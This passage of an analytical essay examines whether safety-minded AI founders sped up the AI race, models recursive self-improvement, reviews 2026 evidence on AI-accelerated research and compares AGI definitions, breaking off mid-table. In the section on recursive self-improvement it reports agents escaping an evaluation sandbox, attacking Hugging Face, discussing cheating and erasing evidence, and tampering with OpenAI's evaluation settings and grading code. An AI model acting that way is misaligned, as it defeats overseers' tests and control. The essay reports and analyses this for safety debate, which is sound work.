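Ngo responds by citing a result from OpenAI. The people who rated InstructGPT's answers preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) to a 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 that had only learnt to imitate good answers. RLHF seemed to help as much as making the model more than 100 times larger. However, the safety researcher Beth Barnes pointed out that the small model had been trained to please those same raters, and Ngo agreed in the comments that accounting for this could greatly reduce the figure. He is still bothered that Christiano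 left such a striking result out of his assessment after helping to produce it.

Ngo also mentions Sydney, the early Bing chatbot, which he says was not trained with RLHF and which became notorious for threatening users and declaring its love for them. He takes this as a sign of how much RLHF did for ChatGPT, but it may equally support Christiano's view. Microsoft released Sydney to the public anyway, and people queued up to talk to it, so without RLHF there would probably still have been popular chatbots, but they would have been less pleasant and less reliable.

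Marks defended the research on scientific grounds. He argued that if Christiano had gone straight to having AIs debate each other and it had seemed to work, nobody could have told whether the debate was helping or whether human ratings alone would have done as well. Marks also said that as he read Ngo's list of Christiano's choices, he kept thinking he would have made the same ones, and that this worried him.

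Another commenter recalled that Yudkowsky, a critic of the AI companies, had praised OpenAI's work on human feedback. According to a correction, he had been pleased by a later paper on summarising text, in which the researchers expected the method to break if they pushed it too hard and then measured where it broke. Ngo said that Yudkowsky's reaction moved him a bit towards thinking the research had been a reasonable bet that only looks bad in hindsight. This is a real concession, because Ngo's larger argument depends on people having reasoned badly at the time.

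### Two books, and a retraction

Two journalists with no stake in the alignment community's disputes have also concluded that safety arguments backfired at the AI companies. Ngo quotes both and thinks each is only partly right.

In *The Infinity Machine*, his book about Hassabis and DeepMind, Sebastian Mallaby writes that the race began when Amodei, Irving and Christiano pushed for much larger models. He means the step up to GPT-2, which Christiano told Ngo he hadn't supported. Mallaby also writes that Irving's arrival "tipped the balance at DeepMind", and Ngo, who worked there until 2020, agrees on this point.

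Hao goes further in *Empire of AI* (2025). She describes how OpenAI treated AGI as inevitable and justified building ever more powerful models as a way to prepare itself and everyone else for it. She thinks OpenAI's actions were far from inevitable, and that only a company with its billionaires, its ideology and Altman's talent for raising money could have set off a race to build such enormous models. Ngo disagrees that large language models could have come only from OpenAI, and thinks Hao doesn't take the falling price of computing seriously enough.

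That correction counts against his own June claim. If chips were getting cheap enough for somebody to build these models anyway, Microsoft, Meta and Google would have encountered them eventually without OpenAI. Hao's account would support his counterfactual better than the account he defends.

Ngo has also had to correct a claim about Amodei. In January 2020, OpenAI researchers led by Amodei published a paper on scaling laws, which showed that a language model's errors fall smoothly and predictably as developers add computing power, data and parameters. Companies could now estimate how much better a bigger model would be before paying for it. Ngo originally wrote that Amodei had been unwilling to hold back even this paper. Commenters then produced evidence that OpenAI had held it back for about six months, and one had heard from a well-placed source that Amodei opposed publishing it. Ngo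 withdrew the claim, explaining that he had inferred it from Amodei's position as senior author. His essay still treats the paper's release as a sign that Amodei wasn't following a coherent plan, but that argument now looks weaker too.

### What Microsoft, Google and Meta were doing

Eight researchers at Google invented the transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models, in 2017 to improve machine translation. OpenAI built GPT-1 on it the next year, and Google soon released BERT, a transformer trained to fill in missing words, which it later used in its search engine. Fear of AGI had little influence on the development of the transformer or BERT.

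The next two years are a fair test of how far ahead OpenAI was. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters in February 2019. Nvidia trained a model with 8.3 billion that summer, Google one with 11 billion in the autumn, and Microsoft one with 17 billion by February 2020, then the largest any company had announced. GPT-3 followed in May with 175 billion. Other companies had made the largest model about eleven times bigger in a year. At that pace, one of them would have matched GPT-3 around the beginning of 2021, about nine months after it came out. This rough estimate probably overstates how fast OpenAI's rivals would have moved on their own, since they had all seen GPT-2 and some were trying to beat it.

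Google could easily have afforded to train GPT-3. Lambda, a cloud computing company, estimated that the training would cost about $4.6 million, roughly what Google's parent company made in profit every hour that year. But Google lacked somebody senior enough who believed that making models ten times bigger was worth doing, and this is the best evidence for Ngo's view that belief mattered. A team needs less conviction to run a cheaper experiment, though. If the price of computing halves every two and a half years, a $4.6 million experiment costs about $1.2 million after five, and at some point a curious team with no theory of AGI will try it.

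In June 2019 Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, sent Nadella and Bill Gates an email headed "Thoughts on OpenAI", which became public in 2024 through the American government's antitrust case against Google. Scott admitted that he had been dismissive when OpenAI and DeepMind were competing to play games, but he became "very, very worried" when he looked into the gap between Google and Microsoft in training language models. Microsoft had taken about six months to replicate BERT, and he thought the company was several years behind. Nadella forwarded the email to his finance chief to explain why he wanted to do the deal, and Microsoft invested its $1 billion in OpenAI the following month.

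So at least one of the three companies, Microsoft, was racing before it had much reason to fear OpenAI. Scott was worried about Google, and about products such as search and email, so this looks a lot like ordinary competition. Microsoft's own engineers had just taken six months to copy a year-old model, and the company used OpenAI to catch up. Without OpenAI, Nadella would still have been worried and would have had to spend the money on something else, perhaps on those engineers.

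Google's history gives evidence both for and against Ngo's argument. Larry Page, its co-founder, was saying in 2000 that artificial intelligence would be the ultimate version of Google, and the company had owned DeepMind for nearly two years when OpenAI was founded. In 2018 Pichai called AI more profound than electricity or fire. So it is hard to argue that OpenAI forced Google to take AI seriously. But Google had a capable chatbot, LaMDA, in 2021 and didn't release it to the public. After ChatGPT came out, Google's managers declared a "code red", and within months the company had announced a rival, Bard, and merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory. Nadella needed OpenAI's models to be able to say of Google, in February 2023, "I want people to know that we made them dance."

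Zuckerberg set up Facebook's AI laboratory in 2013 under Yann LeCun, who thought then, and still thinks, that worry about AGI takeover is misplaced. For most of the next decade Meta treated AI as a research subject and a way to rank posts and advertisements. In June 2025 Zuckerberg created Meta Superintelligence Labs and hired the chief executive of Scale AI, a data company, to run it. That month Meta also paid $14.3 billion for nearly half of Scale AI and offered OpenAI researchers enormous pay to join. In July Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence was "now in sight".

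This is a problem for Ngo's claim that these chief executives don't really believe in superintelligence. Zuckerberg may just be using a fashionable word, but the amount he is spending makes that less likely. The evidence for Nadella is mixed. In February 2025 he dismissed companies' announcements that they had reached AGI as "nonsensical benchmark hacking" and said he would rather look for faster economic growth. Nine months later Microsoft had its own superintelligence team, led by Suleyman, the DeepMind co-founder. None of this weakens Ngo's causal claim, because both efforts came well after ChatGPT, and Zuckerberg hired largely from the companies whose founders Ngo blames. If the chief executives have come to believe in superintelligence, that would also fit his claim, since OpenAI could have persuaded them.

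### How much sooner?

Jessica Taylor, who worked at MIRI from 2015 to 2017, asked Ngo what the ratio of alignment to capabilities would have been if nobody had publicly attempted alignment research. She wrote that it is easy to point to alignment research that sped up capabilities, but that this doesn't settle the comparison. Ngo replied that he mainly wanted to show leaders working against their own stated goals, so that people could agree something was wrong with how those leaders made decisions. That is a reasonable aim, but it doesn't answer her question.

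A commenter under *What just happened?* gave the only number in the discussion. He thought the safety community had brought things forward by 24 to 48 months at most, and noted that companies with no connection to it had been scaling up neural networks since 2012. He gave no calculation. For large language models, a year or two fits the sizes of the models up to 2020, but is perhaps a little high for GPT-3 alone.

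The chatbot boom is harder to date. Two engineers who had left Google, frustrated that it wouldn't release their work, founded Character.AI and opened its chatbot to the public in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT. Meta had released one that August. Neither caused nearly as much excitement as ChatGPT, probably in part because ChatGPT was trained with human feedback, a method safety researchers had developed. Amodei has said that Anthropic also had a working chatbot before ChatGPT and held it back for fear of accelerating the race. Ngo gives the company credit for this, but holding back delayed the race very little because OpenAI launched anyway.

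Cases where people kept ideas quiet give some evidence of how much one group can affect the pace of AI development. Janus, an independent researcher, knew that models reason better if they write out their steps first more than a year before the technique became common. Ngo understands that she kept fairly quiet about it to avoid speeding up AI development. Someone who had urged the open research group EleutherAI to keep quiet about the same technique now isn't sure that it made any difference. Jan Kulveit, who leads an alignment group in Prague, said that at a retreat in early 2023 his colleagues discussed giving models somewhere to think, like a person with a whiteboard, and building software around them so they could act as agents. They didn't write up either idea, but the industry had both within about two years.

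These cases suggest that when a useful idea is close to being discovered, one group's silence delays it by months, or maybe a year. They don't show what would have happened if everyone worried about AGI had stayed out of the field from the start, because OpenAI had already brought in plenty of money and competitors by the time these groups kept quiet. Without OpenAI, fewer people would have been looking for the next advance, and fewer would have been sharing ideas with them.

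Safety-minded founders and researchers probably brought the public race forward by one to four years, mostly by believing in scale before others did and by making language models pleasant to talk to. Microsoft and Google were already commercial rivals, as Scott's email shows. Nobody knows how much of today's spending would exist without the safety-minded groups, since if there had been no boom in 2023, investors might have made up for it in 2026 with cheaper chips.

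A later race would not necessarily have been milder, either. If Google and Meta had reached the same point in 2026 without OpenAI or Anthropic, the people in charge might never have heard a colleague argue that their product could kill everyone. Several of Ngo's critics think this would have been worse, and that it is better for people who fear AI to work at the companies building it. Ngo can answer that those people are a large part of why there is a race. Records from the 2010s can't settle the disagreement, because they can't show how Pichai and Zuckerberg would have behaved with powerful AI and no one around them who feared it.

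## Will recursive self-improvement decide who shapes the future?

Ngo contrasts the AI that arrived with the AI Eliezer Yudkowsky used to describe, a "brain in a box in a basement". In Yudkowsky's picture, a small team builds a program that can rewrite itself, and within weeks or even hours it is far ahead of everyone else on Earth. The economist Robin Hanson, in a 2008 blog debate with Yudkowsky, expected progress to come from many groups that copied and traded with one another. Hanson came closer on the points an outsider can check. Several firms build the leading models, they sell most of them to the public, and each model is usually somewhat better than the last.

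In *What just happened?*, Ngo credits Paul Christiano, who argued for a much slower takeoff than Yudkowsky did. In 2018, Christiano defined a slow takeoff as one in which the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. That would still be fast, since an economy growing 3% a year takes about 23 years to double. He also thought RSI would ramp up continuously, but a continuous process can still end in an explosion. People did nearly all AI research until about 2025, so the steady progress of those years is weak evidence about what happens when AI does the research.

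The gradual arrival hasn't reassured Yudkowsky or Nate Soares, MIRI's president. *More Was Possible*, Asterisk's review of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that roughly the first two thirds of the book retell the sudden-takeoff story of 2005 to 2008, and points out that there have been developments since then. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) lists what happened in the year after the book came out: Anthropic stumbled on a model that could hack as well as a nation state, AI agents broke loose inside OpenAI in May, and by July they were attacking other companies. Soares now thinks it more likely than not that humanity has less than ten years left, according to *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade* (Gioino, 2026).

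The July attack is the best evidence against relaxing. OpenAI was running agents through a cybersecurity evaluation in an environment it believed was isolated. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated in August and found that about 1,200 of the agents had been communicating on an unauthorised message board. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They seem mainly to have been trying to learn how OpenAI scored the evaluation. Thompson (2026) reports in *AI Safety Is Having a Moment* that the agents exchanged tens of thousands of messages, some about how to cheat and erase the evidence. OpenAI says five agents also got into its own research computers on 19 July, changed evaluation settings and took private grading code. On 20 July, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company shut down the service that ran its training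 environments. It then paused reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks.

These agents weren't improving themselves, and OpenAI stopped them. But they tampered with the tests a company uses to decide whether its models are safe, which is worrying when the company is about to hand more of its research to such agents. Competition between many firms and a public product line didn't prevent this. Gradual progress did help in one respect, because the agents were weak enough to catch and everyone else could learn from the incident.

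### The arithmetic of an explosion

The statistician I. J. Good described the intelligence explosion in 1965. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky identifies the main unknown as the return on "cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much further an AI improves by applying its intelligence to AI research. Economists have a fairly simple way to write this down.

Let A be the level of AI software, measured by how much useful work a fixed stock of chips can do with it, and let R be research effort. Then

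growth rate of A = k × R^λ × A^(−β).

Here the constant k sets the overall pace. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort helps. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the pace. A lower λ means researchers are duplicating one another's work or getting in each other's way. The exponent β measures how quickly improvements get harder as researchers use up the easy ones.

With a fixed number of human researchers, R stays constant and progress slows. If AI does all the research, software that is twice as good gives the company twice as much research effort from the same chips. R then rises in proportion to A, and the growth rate becomes proportional to A^(λ−β). Progress accelerates if λ is greater than β, that is, if r = λ/β is greater than 1. When λ is 1, r is the number of times software doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort.

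Each doubling of A takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. The table shows the results for λ = 1 and a first doubling of 12 months.

| r | First four doublings, in months | Software after three years, compared with the start | Later course |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2 | 68 times | Series ends near month 41 |
| 1.2 | 12, 10.7, 9.5, 8.5 | 11 times | Series ends near month 110 |
| 0.7 | 12, 16, 22, 29 | 5 times | Each doubling is slower than the last |

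When r is 2, the model fits infinitely many doublings into about 41 months. That can't happen, so some limit the formula leaves out must slow growth before then. Even so, the large difference between 68 times and 5 times after three years comes from r, which researchers struggle to estimate to within a factor of two.

An r just above 1 gives an explosion only in the technical sense. At 1.2, the fourth doubling still takes more than eight months, which leaves governments and competitors time to react. Politically, the difference between 1.2 and 2 may matter more than the difference between 0.9 and 1.1, although people often argue as though everything depended on whether r is above 1.

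### Chips and experiments

The formula assumes that research needs only thinking. AI researchers also have to run experiments, and these use chips.

Suppose research effort depends on both thinking and experiments, with thinking counting for a share *a* and experiments for the rest. If the supply of chips is fixed, an explosion requires *a* × r to be greater than 1. If r is 2 again and *a* is three quarters, the first four doublings take 12, 10, 8.5 and 7 months, and the series ends after more than six years instead of three and a half. If *a* is one half, every doubling takes 12 months and there is no explosion. If *a* is below one half, each doubling takes longer than the one before.

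Even this is optimistic if thinking can't replace experiments. If every idea needs a certain amount of computing to test, then beyond some point adding more AI researchers only makes the wait for computing longer. Training also takes time, and a three-month run still takes three months even if the people or programs that planned it work a hundred times faster.

OpenAI provides a small piece of evidence that chips are already scarce. In August, security rules restricted work on its Astra model, and the computing allotted to experiments on models of that class fell by 59% within a week. Researchers almost immediately used about 85% of the freed computing for work on other models, which suggests they already wanted to run many more experiments than their chips allowed.

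But AI companies can work around a shortage of computing power. Better software can reduce the computing each experiment needs, researchers can choose their experiments more carefully, and the companies keep buying chips. In 2025, the economists Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how well thinking substitutes for computing, using a decade of data from four AI companies. In one version of their analysis, the two substituted for each other easily, so scarce chips would not prevent an explosion. In another, which accounted for the growing amount of computing needed for experiments at the scale of the best models, they hardly substituted at all. Nobody has settled which version is right.

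### What researchers estimate for r

The usual way to estimate r is to compare how fast software improves with how fast research effort grows. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed for a given performance in language models was falling about threefold a year, which means software efficiency was doubling about 1.6 times a year. r would be about 1.6 if research effort doubled each year over the same period, and about 0.8 if it quadrupled. Companies don't publish consistent figures on how many people work on algorithms or how much computing power they use, so a researcher can get either answer with reasonable assumptions.

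Epoch's estimates for other kinds of software also fall on both sides of 1, with the chess program Stockfish a little below and computer vision above. In a 2025 analysis, Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought and Tom Houlden used a central value of 1.2 and a range from 0.4 to 3.6. They thought that if AI did all AI research, it would probably compress more than three years of progress into one, and they gave about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten.

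The strongest sceptical case in 2026 comes from the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) estimates that the self-improvement loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He argues that impressive gains on benchmarks translate into much smaller gains in real research, that ideas get harder to find, and that the industry needs exponentially more money and chips just to maintain its current pace. He still expects AI to improve faster than nearly any other technology has, and he admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated it.

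Davidson and Naam are probably not measuring quite the same thing, given how far apart their figures are (1.2 for Davidson, 0.1 to 0.2 for Naam). Davidson analyzes how many more AI researchers a company can run on its chips as software improves. Naam is more interested in whether a better model produces a proportionally better successor. A company could easily double its number of AI researchers and find that they come up with mostly the same ideas.

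The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, whose work Smith (2026) summarises in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, also think AI research ideas are getting harder to find. They find that progress has accelerated, but each unit of it has cost more than the last. In the model's terms, R has risen fast enough to outweigh β. A large investment boom would produce this result whatever the value of r.

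### What the companies measured in 2026

AI now does a great deal of work at the AI companies. By mid-August, OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. Before June, the agents were still doing fewer days of work than the humans. The median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at public prices. Almost none of this use was for high-level planning, and people had to step in during more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

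These are measures of effort, though, and a company can use far more AI without getting better models sooner. Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist and prominent sceptic, lists steps that people tend to overlook between delegating tasks to AI and an intelligence explosion, including automating the work and speeding up progress. He points out that AI already writes nearly all the code at many software firms, but their output has grown only moderately. If a researcher spends half the day coding and AI makes the coding eight times faster, the whole job goes only about 1.8 times faster. Even infinitely fast coding would only double the researcher's speed.

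Decrypt reported in October that Google DeepMind had checked whether AI was speeding up its progress and found no significant effect, even though AI was writing most of its production code. The company's internal index of model ability had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. Its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and investment in the organisation. But in an interview reported by The News International at the end of November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains. He gave no figure to compare with the October measurement. Things may have changed since then, or he may have been using the phrase loosely for any help from AI.

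By contrast, the most thorough outside study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR staff spent eleven weeks examining the company's data on training, staffing and unreleased models, and interviewed about fifteen employees.

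METR based the public part of its case on AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the score has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4.

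Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. On that guess, AI alone would have made Anthropic about 1.7 times as fast if the 1.9 figure is right, or 1.3 times as fast if the true figure is nearer 1.4. Either would be a large effect for tools that barely helped two years earlier.

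Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it didn't want to help its competitors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, takes the redactions as a sign that METR had a stronger case than it could publish. He concedes that someone looking only at public models could argue that the pace hadn't changed, apart from one jump when Anthropic's Mythos model appeared. He also hadn't expected so many people to be surprised. Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher who takes a software-only explosion seriously, had expected AI to speed things up by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

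Anthropic's threshold for "dramatic acceleration" is progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks the company has already crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that its July models posed little catastrophic risk, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed its early-warning threshold. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the review.

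Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. But a single doubling of speed doesn't show that it will compound. Suppose AI joins the research and cuts the doubling time from 12 months to 6. If r is 2, the next three doublings take about 4, 3 and 2 months. If r is 0.7, they take about 8, 11 and 15, and within two years the pace is back to roughly what it was before. The 6-month doubling looks the same in both cases, and METR has been able to observe only about that much. METR saw nothing that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks.

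### Judgement, reliability and short tasks

Two other results from 2026 concern research abilities that people expected AI to lack for longer. TasteVal, published by Jaffe and Sherburn in October, tested how well models choose experiments. Each model designed experiments and drew conclusions on eight open-ended research tasks, while the same coding agent ran every experiment. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing power in reaching the same result as the best attempt on each task among 24 human experts. This efficiency had been doubling about every three months since December 2025. It also matters for the chip shortage, because a researcher who needs fewer experiments can do more with the same chips. But choosing experiments for eight tasks that an agent can finish with little computing power is very different from deciding what a company should train next.

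In August, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues reported that AI agents working as alignment researchers at Anthropic had reduced ten measurable failures in small models, including deception and sycophancy. The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. Each failure already had a test that gave a score, and agents do very well when they can try hundreds of things and see how the score changes. Much of capabilities research also has such scores, but there is no such test for whether a superintelligence is aligned. The result is therefore probably better evidence about recursive self-improvement than about whether anyone can align a superintelligence.

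The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel compares AI research with mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and where, in three years, AI went from failing at addition to solving a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. He thinks AI research also has answers that AI can check and plenty of easy discoveries that people haven't had time to make. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel 2026), he nevertheless rejects the idea that today's models could do all white-collar work, having argued for a year and a half that they lack basic abilities to learn on the job. The comparison with mathematics is good but limited, because a computer can check a proof cheaply, whereas an idea for training models may work at small scale and fail in a training run that costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

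Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, focuses on reliability. METR measures the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete at a given success rate. Naam extrapolated this measure to the best models of 1 September and got 26.7 hours at 80% success. He calculates that this is 133 times what OpenAI finds in its own work (about 12 minutes) and 177 times what Google finds (about 9 minutes). Work inside a company is much messier than a benchmark, and a model may fail because a colleague gave it vague instructions or because the task was impossible.

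The twelve-minute figure and OpenAI's statement in September that its agents can do some tasks that take a skilled researcher days can both be true, though they seem to conflict. An agent may sometimes finish a three-day task when a person corrects it along the way, and still fail more than one time in five at half-hour tasks when left alone. For a loop that runs without people, the success rate without help matters more. If a project has 20 steps and each works 80% of the time, the whole project works about 1% of the time unless somebody notices the mistakes.

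Naam's comparison includes very little data from Anthropic, the company that reports the largest acceleration. He criticises Anthropic for publishing less than its rivals, which leaves outsiders knowing less about its everyday reliability than about theirs.

Measurement is getting harder. In a randomised trial METR ran in 2025, 16 experienced developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, but believed it had made them 20% faster. By early 2026, METR (2026) thought newer tools did speed developers up, but the trial had become unreliable, partly because many developers no longer wanted to do the tasks without AI. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report the same difficulty with benchmarks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The trial is a reason not to rely too heavily on researchers' own estimates of their speed-up, even when the researchers build the tools.

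### Would an explosion put one actor in control?

*The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) separates three claims that people tend to bundle together: that AI will soon automate AI research, that this will quickly produce superintelligence, and that superintelligence will transform the world very soon afterwards. Someone could believe all three without knowing who will end up in charge. The one-ring view also requires a fourth claim, that whoever reaches superintelligence first can keep everyone else from catching up.

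The growth model gives it some support when applied to the earlier example of two firms six months apart. If r is 2, the leader's software is about 1.5 times as good as the follower's at month 12, 4.9 times at month 36 and 16 times at month 39. If r is 0.7, the leader's is 1.4 times as good at month 12 and only 1.2 times by month 36.

Bensinger and colleagues argue that AI is unlikely to stay near human level for long. In the board game Go, AI went within a year from never having won a match against any professional to never losing one to the strongest. They expect superintelligence to surpass people in economic, scientific and military ability. A firm that had such a system a few months before its rivals could in principle break into their computers and slow their research. Anthropic's Mythos model makes this less far-fetched. Anthropic responded by starting a project to head off a cybersecurity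 crisis, but a less scrupulous company, or a government that took over the model, might have used that lead against its rivals.

Such a lead would have to overcome several obstacles. Software that is 4.9 times as good gives no advantage against a rival with five times as many chips. Rivals also hire each other's staff and study each other's products, and spies can steal a model. With r at 2, a follower that stole the leader's software at month 36 would save about six months of work. A superintelligence that designs a better chip or weapon also still needs somebody to build it, which takes factories, permits and electricity. Armies and courts could interfere during that time.

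The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949. It did not gain control of the future, or even stop the Soviet Union from taking over Eastern Europe in those years. Someone who thinks recursive self-improvement will be decisive can fairly reply that an atomic bomb couldn't design the next weapon or run an economy. But the bomb was the most powerful weapon anyone had ever built, and having it first gave the United States much less of an advantage than people on both sides expected.

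The Hugging Face attack raises another difficulty, because OpenAI was one of the leaders in July and yet, for a while, didn't control the agents on its own computers. If research sped up tenfold while oversight stayed the same, the leading company might be the first to lose control instead of gaining it. For this reason, many of the safety advocates who take an intelligence explosion most seriously don't want anyone to win.

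Somebody could also take power without an intelligence explosion. Davidson and two colleagues at Forethought argued in 2025 that a small group could do it with AI only good enough to replace soldiers and officials. Coups often fail because people refuse to carry out orders, and AI loyal to one leader wouldn't refuse. A president could do this with an ordinary lead in AI over his own citizens, even if he weren't ahead of any foreign laboratory.

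Ngo himself doesn't expect a software-only explosion. This matters for control because software is the part of AI that one company can improve alone, inside its own data centres. If faster progress needs many more chips, it also needs chip factories, the machines in them and enormous amounts of power, all of which belong to other firms and are spread across several countries. The leading company would have to bargain with those firms, and outsiders would see the buildings going up. No government controls the whole supply chain, though one that did would be in a stronger position.

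Smith suspects that the whole debate is about the wrong thing. In his preface to Naam's essay, he writes that the AI of 2040 "is going to look godlike" whether or not an intelligence explosion happens in 2027. If he is right, slow growth is no reason to stop worrying about AI, since many of the dangers people associate with an explosion would only be delayed. But during that delay, people other than the first firm to automate its research would have about fourteen years in which they could affect the outcome, through elections, lawsuits, wars and ordinary business.

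## Do people who expect AGI by 2027 or 2028 make predictions that can be checked?

People who set aside slower plans because they expect AGI by 2027 or 2028 should be able to say what they expect to see by then, but Ngo thinks hardly any of them can. In the June post he says that almost everyone planning around such dates has only a "vibes-based definition of AGI", and he suggests bets he expects them to turn down, on whether Dyson spheres, self-replicating nanotechnology or brain emulations will exist by 2028. His exceptions are Paul Christiano and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who founded the AI Futures Project.

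### What would count as AGI

In 2022, Ngo said on Filan's podcast, AXRP, that AGI is AI that performs about as well as people on a wide range of tasks because it shares their general intelligence. He admitted this was "not a very precise definition". In 2023 he proposed a more precise one on LessWrong. He called a system a one-hour AGI if it beats most human experts at most intellectual tasks when the experts get an hour for each, and he defined one-second, one-month and one-year AGIs the same way. He guessed that the systems of the time were one-second AGIs and would become one-hour AGIs in a couple of years.

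Other definitions of AGI come from OpenAI's 2018 charter, a 2023 paper by Google DeepMind researchers that sorts AI into levels, and the rules the forecasting site Metaculus uses to settle its main AGI question. The AI Futures Project instead uses milestones, defined in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) and earlier updates.

| Definition | What counts | Who could score it |
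|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work | Nobody, until someone lists the work and sets a standard |
| DeepMind's "Competent AGI" | Matches the median skilled adult on a wide range of non-physical tasks | An outside tester with an agreed set of tasks |
| Metaculus | One system passes a long Turing test and two exams, and assembles a model car | Anyone |
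| Ngo's one-hour AGI | Beats most experts at most intellectual tasks that they get an hour for | An outside tester with many timed tasks |
| Automated Coder | The leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI to code | Mainly the company |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | A company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human ones without AI | Mainly the company |
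| Top-Expert-Dominating AI | Better than top experts at virtually all intellectual tasks | An outside tester, with difficulty |

The Metaculus question is the easiest to settle, but it requires a system to assemble a model car, and few people who plan their careers around AGI are thinking of that task. A system could prove a famous theorem and still not count because it failed to assemble the car. A test based on Turing's 1947 proposal would have a similar problem. *agi (disambiguation)*, from jasmi.news, recounts that he proposed machines that would do all the work of a human computer, a clerk who did calculations, ten thousand times faster. Electronic machines passed that test decades ago, but nobody concluded that they had general intelligence.

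OpenAI's charter, by contrast, describes something people care about but gives no way to measure it. In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that independent experts would have to verify any announcement by OpenAI that it had reached AGI, which suggests that neither company thought the definition was enough to settle the question.

Some claims about when AGI will arrive are certainly vague in the way Ngo complains about. In a passage on Simon Willison's Weblog (2026), the novelist Robin Sloan declared in January 2026 that AGI had already arrived and that we will never know exactly when. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) recalls that the programmer Andrej Karpathy thought in October 2025 that AI agents would need another decade. Two months later, after trying new ones, he had "never felt this much behind as a programmer". The article describes the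 general change of opinion as the vibes doing "a hard 180-degree turn", so Ngo's use of the word "vibes" is reasonably fair.

Definitions based on jobs have a further problem, because AI that could do a job may not be doing it. A post on Astral Codex Ten gave a 25% chance that AI would be intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2027. A commenter reasoned that if half of those jobs disappear within ten years, employment should fall by about 5% a year, so he offered to bet on whether it would fall 5% by the end of 2027. He then conceded that the losses would probably start slowly and speed up, which gives someone who believes the forecast a good reason to decline the bet.

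### Kokotajlo and Christiano

In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, Kokotajlo published a year-by-year forecast called "What 2026 Looks Like". According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, a reader who didn't check the date could take the forecast for a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the next four years. Scott Alexander, who writes that blog, is a friendly judge because he has worked with Kokotajlo on forecasts. But the forecast's errors are easy to check. Kokotajlo expected America to restrict chip exports to China in 2024 and AI to beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, and both happened in late 2022. He also expected a wave of AI propaganda that mostly didn't come.

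Christiano's best-known prediction whose deadline has passed is about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for exceptional school students. In an exchange with Yudkowsky, he gave AI about an 8% chance of winning a gold medal by 2025 and a 4% chance of solving the hardest problem. Yudkowsky put the chance of gold at 16% or more. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems, which was enough for gold, but neither solved the hardest. Yudkowsky had given gold twice the probability that Christiano had, so a reader who had trusted them equally should now favour Yudkowsky two to one on this sort of question. This is only weak evidence against Christiano, and neither of them had thought gold was likely.

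Christiano's prediction that the world economy will double over four years before it doubles in a single year can also be checked, but not yet. Doubling in four years would take growth of about 19% a year.

### Scoring "AI 2027"

Kokotajlo's most detailed forecast is *AI 2027*, a scenario he wrote with Alexander and colleagues (2025). In it, a fictional company automates coding early in 2027 and has superintelligence by the end of that year. Kokotajlo and his coauthors thought 2027 was the single most likely year for AGI, but their medians were somewhat later. The median can be later than the most likely year because AGI can't arrive much before that year but can easily arrive decades after it.

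In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) scored the AI 2027 project's predictions for 2025, and in August the project scored its predictions for part of 2026.

| Prediction | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
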